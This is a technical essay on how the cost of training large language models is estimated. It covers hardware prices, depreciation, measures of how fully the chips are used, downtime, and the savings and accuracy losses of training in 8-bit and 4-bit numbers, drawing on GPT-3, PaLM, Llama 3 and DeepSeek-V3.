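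Epoch AI argued that estimates based on rental prices are at least twice as high as a developer's true cost. In August 2022 Google offered a 55% discount on its TPUs for a three-year commitment, and presumably still made a profit. This objection applies less to Li's estimate than to most, because he started from a low price. Because other estimates were much higher than its own, Epoch AI doubled its hardware-based figures, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.4 to 10 times the original. For GPT-3 this gives $2.2 million, with an interval of $0.4 million to $11 million.

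### The 2024 study

Cottier and colleagues replaced the fixed two-year life with gradual depreciation. In their model, hardware loses 28% of its value (0.14 orders of magnitude) each year because newer chips do the same work for less. They charge a training run for the value the hardware loses during the run. They also include the cost of the rest of the server and the network between servers, which their 2023 predecessor left out.

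Their inputs for the V100 allow a reconstruction of its hourly cost. The chip sold for $11,458 in 2018. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 1.69 for the server and 1.23 for the network, which gives $23,800. If OpenAI began training GPT-3 in about March 2020, the hardware had been available for 1.7 years:

value at the start = $23,800 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.7) ≈ $13,800

cost per hour = $13,800 × 0.14 × ln(10) ÷ 8,760 ≈ $0.51

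This is almost the same as the $0.52 of the 2023 study, although the two calculations have little in common. Counting the server and network doubles the price, but the hardware has already lost 42% of its value by the time of the run, and it loses the rest more slowly than over a two-year life. The cost of 3.55 million hours is again $1.8 million. Cottier and colleagues' own results also imply about $1.8 million for the final run. They put GPT-3's hardware cost over its whole development at $4 million, and their median assumption is that development takes 2.2 times as much computation as the final run.

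In this method, precision affects the hourly price only through the depreciation rate. The rate of 0.14 comes from a trend in FP32 price-performance, and Cottier and colleagues note that lower-precision formats would give a faster rate. This makes little difference for GPT-3, because with faster depreciation the hardware is worth less when training starts but loses a larger share of its value during the run. Using Bergal's trend for tensor cores, a tenfold fall in price every 4.5 years, would raise the hourly cost from $0.51 to $0.58.

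How good are such estimates? Cottier and colleagues checked theirs against two models of GPT-3's size whose costs are known independently.

| Model | Cost derived from developers' reports | Estimate, amortized | Estimate, cloud rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | $1.2 million | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |

Neither reported cost is exact. BLOOM's developers knew the cost of the whole project, and Cottier and colleagues assigned 37% of it to the final run because that run used 37% of the energy. For OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, the cost comes from a rough figure of $2,500 an hour in the team's logbook. Still, the amortized estimate is too low for both models, by a third for BLOOM and by 65% for OPT-175B. If it were equally low for GPT-3, the true cost would be between $2.7 million and $5.1 million. Two models are too few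 to justify a correction, but they suggest that $1.8 million is nearer the low end of a range than its middle.

Cottier and colleagues' cloud estimates use the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested from providers were often well below list prices. On average, these estimates were twice as high as the amortized ones. Cottier and colleagues prefer amortization for the largest models, whose developers usually own their hardware or have private agreements for it.

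The cost of a final run is also only part of what a company spends to develop a model. Training the seven smaller versions of GPT-3 in OpenAI's paper took another 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, 14% as much as the largest, not counting failed runs and other experiments. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost of four models, including GPT-3, and that most of the rest went to researchers and engineers. If that range holds for GPT-3, its $4 million of hardware implies a total of roughly $6 million to $9 million. NVIDIA suggested that OpenAI used 10,000 V100s, which would have cost about $240 million to buy outright, at $23,800 each including servers and networking.

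### Growth in cost and later data

Uncertainty about prices affects estimates of the growth of training costs much less than estimates of their level, as with utilization in OpenAI's compute trend. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI calculated costs for 48 systems trained on NVIDIA GPUs, both from the actual hardware and from the general price trend. The costs based on actual hardware were about twice as high on average, but both sets grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. Likewise, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 using amortized costs, and 2.5 using cloud prices.

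Forecasts based on this growth are also fairly robust to errors in the cost estimates. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and projected that a training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. If GPT-4 cost twice as much, as cloud prices would suggest, the projected date would be less than ten months earlier.

Epoch AI's summary of the study's first release reported 2.4-fold growth based on up to 45 models, and the revised version found the same growth using 41. In September 2025, Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) still used Epoch AI's 2024 data, in 2023 dollars.

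A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database with data up to July 2026, also counts amortized hardware plus energy. It indicates that the record cost of a training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. That is a factor of 2.0 a year over three years and four months, somewhat slower than the earlier trend. But the database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may be missing a more expensive run.

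## PaLM and the measurement of utilization, 2022

Cost estimates often have to assume a utilization because developers rarely publish one. Even published figures were hard to compare before 2022 because engineers counted operations in two ways. In April 2022, Google researchers (Chowdhery et al.) described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, and gave the two counts separate names. PaLM's utilization was 46.2% by one count and 57.8% by the other.

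### Operations that training repeats

The two counts differ because chips run short of memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and in a large model these can take up more memory than the chips have. A common remedy is to discard most activations and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them.

If the forward pass is one unit of work, the backward pass is two. Recalculating all the activations adds another forward pass, so the chip does four units of work when the model requires only three. Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts all four units, while model FLOPs utilization (MFU) counts only the required three. Both metrics use the same peak FLOP/s as the denominator, so with full recomputation MFU is three quarters of HFU.

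Recomputation, which repeats earlier operations, takes time and money but does not improve the model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, called it "an immense tax".

A test at NVIDIA shows how HFU can mislead. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, timed a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s. With full recomputation, its MFU was 42.1%. They then recomputed only the part of the attention step where activations take a lot of memory but few operations to recompute, and divided other activations among the GPUs. MFU rose to 54.2%, so the same training would finish 29% faster. HFU would have fallen slightly, from about 56% to 55%, despite the speedup.

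### PaLM's 46.2%

MFU compares the number of tokens a system processes per second with the number it could process at peak speed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) writes out PaLM's formula, which can be rearranged as

MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12LHQT) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

N is the number of weights, and 6N is the same count per token as for GPT-3. The second term is for attention. L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (units that each compare tokens in their own way), Q the size of a head and T the number of tokens in a sequence. In each layer, attention compares a token with the T tokens of its sequence and then combines information from them. Each step needs HQT multiply-adds, or 2HQT FLOP, so the two steps need 4HQT. Including the backward pass triples this to 12HQT per layer.

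PaLM has 118 layers with 48 heads of size 256, and Google trained it on sequences of 2,048 tokens. *PaLM* (2023), a reader's summary of the paper, gives the speed as 238,300 tokens per second. The system had 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Their peak is 275 TFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, according to Jouppi and Swing (2023), in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*. The calculation is then

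6N = 6 × 540 × 10^9 = 3.24 × 10^12 FLOP per token

12LHQT = 12 × 118 × 48 × 256 × 2,048 ≈ 0.036 × 10^12 FLOP per token

238,300 × 3.276 × 10^12 ≈ 7.81 × 10^17 FLOP/s

7.81 × 10^17 ÷ (6,144 × 275 × 10^12) ≈ 46.2%

Without the attention term the result is 45.7%.

In Google's announcement of the model, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported only the HFU of 57.8% and called it the highest yet for a language model of this scale. HFU was 1.25 times MFU because the chips did a quarter more arithmetic than the model required, equivalent to repeating about three quarters of the forward pass. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts PaLM's training at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which excludes the repeated work. Dividing this total by 57.8% of peak speed therefore gives a training time and a cost that are 20% too low.

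The PaLM paper also worked out the MFU of earlier models. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* reproduces the results in rounded form:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | V100 | 21% |
| Gopher | 280 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 32% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | about 530 | 2,240 A100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 540 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |

The value for GPT-3 is close to the 20% implied by OpenAI's measured speed. Google used the comparison to advertise its chips, but noted that PaLM's figure isn't directly comparable with the others. PaLM runs its attention and feedforward layers in parallel, which is faster than the standard design. In separate tests with standard designs, Google measured 44–56% on up to 2,048 chips, though it did not train those models to completion.

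The table is weak evidence about the hardware. Megatron-Turing NLG reached 30% utilization on 2,240 A100s. Korthikanti and colleagues ran a model of the same size on the same number of A100s and reached 54.2%. That is 1.8 times as high, a larger gap than the one between Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM. Software and tuning can evidently change the cost of a run as much as a new generation of chips can.

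### Measured runs since PaLM

Meta published unusually detailed measurements for Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-weight model that it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an MFU of 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, where each group of GPUs had less to do because the total amount of data per step stayed the same. Utilization fell to 38% in a later stage with sequences of 131,072 tokens. All three percentages are relative to the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s. Meta didn't need to recompute activations in the main stage, so MFU and HFU should be practically the same there.

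Long sequences make the attention term important. In its benchmarking instructions for the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 × 10^12 per token, which is 9% more than 6N. The attention term per token grows in proportion to sequence length. By this count, it is larger than 6N at 131,072 tokens, so an estimate based on 6N alone would miss more than half of the operations.

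Other large dense models, which use all their weights for every token, have achieved higher utilization. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 55.2% with a 175-billion-weight model on 12,288 GPUs. The GPUs were of the A100's generation, so this percentage was presumably calculated from a peak of 312 TFLOP/s per GPU. Utilization doesn't have to be low on a large cluster, at least up to this size.

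Utilization is often lower for mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that the GPUs must hold all the experts in memory, so adding experts requires more GPUs, but the arithmetic per token grows only with the number of experts in use. The GPUs then have too little arithmetic to keep them busy while they exchange data.

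*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an MFU of 21% for pretraining, measured against the 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's B300, 2,250 TFLOP/s. Each GPU therefore achieved about 470 TFLOP/s, more than the 400 that Meta got from each H100 at 41% MFU. An estimate that assumed Meta's utilization would still put the cost of training Beam at about half the actual figure.

For these models, N in the formula is the number of weights that each token uses. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI applied the same principle to older models. Each token passes through only half of the weights of T5, a translation-style model from Google, so OpenAI counted 3 FLOP per weight instead of 6. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training systems, uses the number of active weights but substitutes the total when the active number is unavailable. If a model uses a tenth of its weights per token, this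 substitution makes its MFU up to ten times too high. For Google's chips, the benchmark divides by only the time the chips spent on the model's arithmetic. This excludes waiting time, one of the main things that MFU should reflect.

Low utilization can also change which design needs the least GPU time. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), researchers trained several mixture-of-experts models on 64 GPUs. Over most of the range they tested, a model that used 5.6 billion weights per token needed fewer operations to reach the same accuracy than one that used 7 to 8.5 billion. The comparison changed when they divided the operations by each run's MFU, which gives a quantity proportional to GPU time.

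Reinforcement learning is harder to summarize in one percentage. The model generates attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Beam's developers note that when generation and training run side by side, the trainer's output also depends on how quickly finished attempts arrive. A training step can have a respectable MFU while the trainer spends much of its time waiting for the next batch. Generation itself usually has low utilization because the model writes one token at a time and memory bandwidth limits the speed. It also adds about 2 FLOP per active weight for every generated token, including tokens in attempts the trainer never uses.

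### Disagreements about what to count

MFU removed one ambiguity, but engineers still make different choices about both the numerator and the denominator. *Innata-0* (2026) reports two MFU values for a single run that trained a video generator, both against the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The value is 25% counting only the network being trained, and 31% including a second, already trained network that encoded the video during each step. Either is defensible, because the run needed the second network's work, but the developers could have encoded the videos in advance and stored the results.

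Reported MFU still sometimes includes recomputation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a job whose software reported an MFU of 26% when hardware counters indicated 34%. The software had left out recomputation, and including it raised the reported "MFU" to 33%. The change brought the two measurements close together, but by PaLM's definition the original 26% was the correct MFU and 33% is an HFU.

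The peak used as the denominator also varies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that its training runs averaged 558 TFLOP/s on H100s. This is 56% of NVIDIA's theoretical peak and 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, the highest speed achieved in practice for matrix multiplication. A reader who multiplied the 70% by the theoretical peak would get a speed 24% too high. The 558 TFLOP/s may also include recomputation. Over the 15,632 GPU-hours of a full run, it comes to 3.1 × 10^22 operations, or about 8.3 per weight per token for a model with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens. PaLM's formula gives about 6.5. If recomputation explains the difference, the MFU was closer to 44%.

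When training uses lower-precision numbers, utilization may be calculated against the peak for a different precision. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak. The result is a good measure of training speed but not of how fully the 4-bit circuits are used, and it could in principle exceed 100%. Developers of 8-bit runs must also choose which peak to divide by, since the H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak.

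### Time that MFU leaves out

Developers usually measure MFU while training is running normally. They pay for the chips at other times too, when a machine has failed, when the job is restarting, or when the system repeats steps that it lost in a crash. A run's cost per useful operation is therefore

hourly price ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP/s × MFU × share of paid time spent on useful training)

Failures are frequent because the GPUs in a large run work in step, so one broken GPU can stop all of them. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, for instance to update software. GPU faults caused 268 of the 419 unplanned interruptions, or 64%. Meta's paper gives 58.7% because the percentage in its largest category doesn't match the count. Useful training still took up more than 90% of the time, and engineers had to intervene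 substantially only three times.

Failure rates from one cluster are a poor guide to another. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs at Meta. If every GPU failed independently at that rate, a job with 16 times as many would stop every half hour, far more often than Llama 3 did. A ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of three months on useful training. In the worst case, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes a run that should have taken 25 days according to its MFU but took 57, and attributes the entire difference to failures. At a fixed price per chip-hour, such a run costs 2.3 times as much as an estimate based on its MFU.

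Even the share of useful time depends on how lost time is defined. *MoFa* (2025) counts start-up, fault recovery and saving backups as lost time, but not the time a job waits in a queue for chips. For a company that owns its chips, that wait also costs money unless another job is using them.

Restarts can also slow the steps that follow. Beam's MFU was 21% once training had settled, but averaged 18% over all the steps it executed, because the system needed time to warm up after each restart. Using 21% for the whole run would underestimate its cost by 14%, even before counting the time when no steps ran. Network problems and competing programs can also slow training without stopping it, by 35% on average in one study that *TrainMover* cites. Whether MFU includes such losses depends on when the engineers measured it.

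Idle chips can have an even larger effect. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 had about 24,000 GPUs, but the run used at most 16,384. The table shows how this could affect cost at an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| What the buyer pays for | Useful share of peak | Dollars per 10^18 useful FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 GPUs, training normally | 41% | 1.37 |
| The same GPUs with 10% of time lost | 37% | 1.52 |
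| The whole cluster, with the other GPUs idle | 25% | 2.28 |

The last row is hypothetical, because Meta could have used the other GPUs for different work. But a company that reserved the whole cluster for one such run would pay two thirds more per useful operation than the MFU implies.

PaLM lost much more time than Llama 3. Heim quotes the paper's figures for chip time: 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps". At peak speed, the chips could have performed 8.3 × 10^24 operations in that time. Training required 2.5 × 10^24, so utilization over the whole period was 30%, compared with the published MFU of 46.2%. Downtime and repeated steps explain part of the gap. Google also used smaller batches early in the run, which probably ran more slowly. An estimate based on the published MFU would underestimate PaLM's chip time, and therefore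 its cost, by about a third.

### Epoch's default utilization

When a developer publishes the chip time but not the utilization, an estimator can use the 30% that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for language models in their guide, published by Epoch AI. They recommend a higher value for other networks because large models must move more data between chips. Their evidence was a handful of reported utilization figures, ranging from 25% for GPT-3 to 62% for a Google system.

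Their list, compiled before the PaLM paper, mixes the two kinds of utilization. It includes figures of 44–52% from a team at NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that counted recomputation. Google multiplied these figures by 0.75 to remove recomputation and got 32–39%. After that correction, the recommended 30% looks about right rather than cautious.

When the training time is known, assuming the default utilization of 30% would overstate the useful operations of GPT-3 and Beam by about 40%. It would understate those of Llama 3 405B by 27%, PaLM by 35% and ByteDance's 175-billion-weight model by 46%. All of these errors are smaller than a factor of two. If the chip time includes interruptions, the default can be more accurate than a measured utilization. For PaLM's total chip time, 30% gives the correct figure of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while 46.2% gives 3.8 × 10^24.

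Epoch AI now fills in missing values from similar models of the same period, but it prefers to count operations directly where it can, which makes those values unnecessary. It still rates an estimate as "confident" if utilization is the only unknown, meaning that the estimate should be correct within a factor of three. The measurements above support that rating, although Beam's 21% is below Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% and suggests that utilization in dense models is a poor predictor of utilization in mixture-of-experts models.

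Published data are too sparse to say much about the trend in utilization. In an analysis of why training runs have grown, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models. Among these, utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.2. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply utilization by 2.6, but the interval is also consistent with no growth, and a shift to mixture-of-experts models could push utilization down.

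## DeepSeek-V3 and training in 8-bit numbers, 2024

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts language model trained mostly with 8-bit numbers (FP8). DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which made the model a famous example of cheap AI. Google had trained PaLM in 16 bits and compared its speed with the chips' 16-bit peak. DeepSeek's chips had an 8-bit peak twice as high as their 16-bit peak, so the same run's utilization is half as high when calculated with the 8-bit peak.

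### What ran in 8 bits

Training takes three matrix multiplications for each layer of weights, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. DeepSeek ran all three in FP8. It kept attention, normalization, the step that picks experts for each token, and the model's first and last layers in 16 or 32 bits. It also stored a 32-bit master copy of the weights to preserve small updates.

In DeepSeek's version of FP8, one bit holds the sign, four hold the exponent and three hold digits, so rounding can change a number by about 6%. The largest possible value is 448, so programs multiply each group of numbers by a scale factor before rounding to make the largest just fit. If one number in the group is unusually large, the scale factor has to be small, and many of the other numbers may round to zero.

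DeepSeek limited this damage by keeping the groups small, so an outlier affects only the values that share its scale factor. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that each scale factor covers either 128 neighbouring activations or a 128 × 128 block of weights.

Adding up the products introduces a second error. The tensor cores of DeepSeek's chips keep only 13 binary digits after the point when they add FP8 products, so small terms disappear from a long sum. After every 128 products, DeepSeek moved the partial sums to the general-purpose cores to be added in FP32. Moving them between the two kinds of circuit takes time. Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers for tensor cores that apply the scale factors themselves. The tensor cores in Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips, can do this.

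Before the main run, DeepSeek compared FP8 with 16-bit training (BF16) on two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion weights. The relative loss of accuracy from FP8 stayed below 0.25%. The exact difference for the full model of 671 billion weights is unknown, because DeepSeek did not also train it in BF16, which would have been expensive.

### One speed and two peaks

DeepSeek used H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market. To comply with American export rules, NVIDIA gave the H800 slower 64-bit arithmetic and reduced the bandwidth between neighbouring GPUs from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its peak speeds for shorter number formats are the same as the H100's. NVIDIA's data sheet for the server version of the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, both with sparsity. The dense peaks, without sparsity, are half as high, at 989 and 1,979, as Tübingen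 ML Cloud's *H100* points out. Because 1,979 is the peak for both BF16 with sparsity and FP8 without it, an author who quotes the figure without specifying which one is meant can easily mislead readers by a factor of two.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

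3.29 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 343 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU

This is 35% of the BF16 peak and 17% of the FP8 peak.

The calculation leaves out attention, which matters more here than it did for PaLM. Zhao and colleagues report two speeds that include it: 432 TFLOP/s if every comparison between two tokens in a sequence is counted, and 385 TFLOP/s if only comparisons with earlier tokens are. The lower count is closer to the work required, because a model that predicts the next token can't use later ones. Training processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs, or about 1,540 tokens per GPU per second. Dividing each speed by that rate gives the operations per token.

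| Operations counted | GFLOP per token | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 222 | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Weights and attention to earlier tokens | 250 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Weights and all attention | 280 | 432 | 44% | 22% |

Including full attention raises the operation count by about a quarter for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 1% for PaLM. Attention was a smaller share of PaLM's operations because PaLM used all 540 billion of its weights for every token. Google's formula for MFU includes all attention, so 44% is the right figure to compare with PaLM's 46%. Zhao and colleagues also divide by the BF16 peak, although most of the operations ran in FP8.

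The run's true speed limit lies between the two peaks. If attention runs at 989 TFLOP/s and everything else at 1,979, the fastest possible average is about 1,780 TFLOP/s, and DeepSeek reached 22% of that. Measurements show that part of the shortfall came from waiting and communication, which FP8 does not speed up. The GPUs work as a pipeline, each passing its results to the next, and they spent 10% of every training step waiting for one another. Up to 20 of each chip's 132 multiprocessors handled communication instead of arithmetic.

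The published GPU-hours may also describe an idealized run. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours. The reported total is within 0.1% of this and is exactly 14.8 times 180,000, the GPU-hours DeepSeek gave per trillion tokens. DeepSeek probably calculated the total from a steady training speed rather than adding up the hours it used. If so, the total leaves out time lost to failures and a slower start, though the omission may be small because DeepSeek described the training as very stable.

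Meta reached almost the same speed with a much larger model. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with 288 billion active weights that Meta was training in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. Meta calls this high utilization but gives no percentage. If the GPUs were H100s, it is 39% of the BF16 peak and 20% of the FP8 peak. Meta had achieved 400 TFLOP/s per GPU in BF16 with Llama 3 405B, a dense model. FP8 therefore brought no gain in operations per second over the older run, although mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently and Behemoth might have been even slower in BF16.

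At the 30% utilization that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for language models, the BF16 peak gives 297 TFLOP/s and the FP8 peak gives 594. Using the BF16 figure would overestimate DeepSeek-V3's cost by 15%, while using the FP8 figure would underestimate it by 42%. Judging from the two runs above, an estimator who knows only that a run used FP8 should probably use the 16-bit peak at 30% utilization, or the FP8 peak at about 20%.

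### What a dollar bought

At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the main stage of training cost $5.33 million. The table shows what the same 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP would cost at other speeds.

| Speed assumed | TFLOP/s per GPU | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved, without attention | 343 | 6.2 × 10^17 | $5.3 million |
| BF16 peak | 989 | 1.8 × 10^18 | $1.8 million |
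| FP8 peak | 1,979 | 3.6 × 10^18 | $0.9 million |
| FP8 peak with sparsity | 3,958 | 7.1 × 10^18 | $0.5 million |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of 5.8. Anyone checking a forecast of FLOP per dollar for 2025, such as researcher Ajeya Cotra's, first has to decide which row the forecast refers to.

Including attention to earlier tokens raises the achieved figure to 6.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The operation count must then include attention too. Dividing 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP, which excludes attention, by the higher figure gives a cost of $4.7 million, which is 11% too low.

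GPT-3 can be compared on nearly the same terms. At OpenAI's measured speed of 24.6 TFLOP/s and Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour, a dollar bought 5.9 × 10^16 FLOP in 2020. DeepSeek got about ten times as much four and a half years later. The chips' 16-bit peak had risen eightfold and utilization, measured against that peak, by a factor of 1.8, while the hourly price was a third higher. The higher utilization figure includes any benefit from FP8. The tenfold gain happens to match the fast trend that Bergal found for tensor cores, but it is based on two runs and two assumed prices. Using the V100's list price of $3.06 an hour instead of Lambda's price would make the gain twentyfold.

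The total of $5.576 million includes about $250,000 for two shorter stages: 119,000 GPU-hours teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 on the final training that turned it into an assistant. DeepSeek said that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It therefore omits the FP8 tests on the two smaller models, without which DeepSeek could hardly have risked the main run. Cottier and colleagues' median assumption is that development takes 2.2 times as much computation as the final run. Applying it would raise the cost to about $12 million, still excluding salaries.

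The total also doesn't show how much money a company would need to repeat the run. The GPUs have to work together in a cluster, and the total covers less than two months' use of one at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network like theirs costs $4,390 per connection. For 2,048 GPUs, that comes to about $9 million, excluding the GPUs themselves, which is well above the quoted cost of training.

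### Is an 8-bit operation worth a 16-bit one?

Cheaper, lower-precision operations save money only if the model learns as much from each one. DeepSeek's tests suggest that it does with FP8, at least when the numbers are scaled in small groups and added carefully. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024), published a month before DeepSeek-V3, offered a general theory of this trade-off.

The theory treats low precision as a loss of weights. A model with N weights, trained in P bits, performs like a somewhat smaller model trained in full precision, with N × f(P) "effective" weights. The share f(P) approaches 1 as the number of bits grows. Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its number of bits, so for D tokens

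cost ∝ N × D × P

The compute needed for a given number of effective weights is then proportional to P ÷ f(P), and the best precision is the P that minimizes this ratio. Very short numbers waste too many weights, while long ones use too much compute for the little accuracy they add. The budget doesn't appear in the ratio, so the best precision should generally be the same for small and large runs.

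In experiments on models with 220 million to 1.6 billion weights, the best precision was near 7 or 8 bits, which implied that 16-bit training was wasteful and FP8 was about right. Kumar and colleagues also warned that the move to lower precision might have to stop before going below 4 bits, because models would then have to be more than four times as large to compensate.

Later work put the optimal precision lower. *QuEST* (2025) used a better rounding method and found that 4 bits beat every higher precision and slightly beat 3 bits. It also reported stable training with 1-bit weights and activations. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the earlier formula fit results for low-precision floating-point numbers poorly. It replaced the single number of bits with separate terms for exponent bits, mantissa bits and the size of the groups that share a scale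 factor, and put the best precision at 4 to 8 bits over a broad range of compute budgets. It also found that at low precision, training on more tokens beyond a certain point can make a model worse.

The disagreement is largely about rounding methods. The share f(P) depends on how a program rounds, so an optimum measured with one method isn't a permanent limit. All these studies also overstate the benefit of short numbers if they weight operations in proportion to bits. That weighting roughly matches peak speeds on the H100, but DeepSeek's and Meta's speeds suggest that halving the bits saves less than half the time on a large cluster. With a smaller saving, the best precision would be higher.

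Counting each 8-bit operation in full is a good approximation for judging how much training a model has received, so DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP are comparable with the same number of 16-bit operations. It is much less clear that they cost DeepSeek half as much as 16-bit operations would have.

### Training in 4 bits

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights that NVIDIA trained twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once mostly in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format. The NVFP4 run was the longest documented test of 4-bit training when the paper appeared.

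A 4-bit floating-point number can take only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVFP4 gives every 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so each number really takes up 4.5 bits. NVIDIA needed several further precautions:

- It kept 16% of the linear layers (the ones that multiply by weights) in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. Training failed when all of them used 4 bits.
- It rounded the backward pass's error signals up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct.
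- It mixed groups of 16 numbers together before rounding in one of the three multiplications, which spreads an outlier over the group.
- It rounded the weights in square blocks, so that the forward and backward passes used the same values.

Attention stayed in higher precision too, as in DeepSeek-V3.

The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end. NVIDIA could reduce this gap by switching to BF16 for the last part of training. On a hard test of general knowledge, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse at programming, with an average of 56.7% against 59.5%, and NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests may be the reason.

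NVIDIA did not report how much faster the 4-bit run was. It gives the peak for 4-bit arithmetic as four times the BF16 peak on its GB200 chips and six times on the GB300. The layers left in BF16 would be enough to keep the whole run from speeding up that much. If they account for 16% of the arithmetic and the rest runs four times as fast, the arithmetic takes 0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 4 = 0.37 of the original time, a speed-up of 2.7. If the rest runs six times as fast, the speed-up is 3.3. Attention and communication would lower both figures.

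*Quartet II* (2026) reports a still lower measured speedup of 1.85 times, from 28,000 tokens per second in BF16 to 52,000 in NVFP4, when training a model with 1.1 billion weights on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card. Operations that the 4-bit method doesn't apply to took up about 60% of the time. This share should shrink in larger models, whose matrix multiplications take longer, but large models also need communication between many GPUs, which this test didn't involve. The BF16 run had an MFU of 92%, and the 4-bit run would have an MFU of about 171% if measured against the same 16-bit peak.

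Is a gain of 1.85 enough to make up for the higher loss? *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* compared several 4-bit methods with BF16 on a model with 8 billion weights. After 160 billion tokens, the loss was 0.87% higher with the best method, which kept the last four blocks of the network in BF16, and 2.88% higher with the worst of the six in its main comparison. To convert these gaps into computation, one can use the formula that *QuEST* also starts from, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

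loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

According to this formula, a BF16 run would need 126 billion tokens to match the best 4-bit run and 77 billion to match the worst. To cost no more than BF16, 4-bit training must therefore be 1.27 times as fast per token with the best method and 2.08 times as fast with the worst. With a speed-up of 1.85, the best method reduces the cost of reaching a given loss by about 30%, and the worst increases it by 12%. These figures are only an illustration, because the speed and the losses come from different models and the formula's constants come from different text, but they show that a loss gap of 1 or 2% can cancel much of the saving. The same gap would have a larger effect in a model that had already seen trillions of tokens, because additional data then lowers the loss very slowly.

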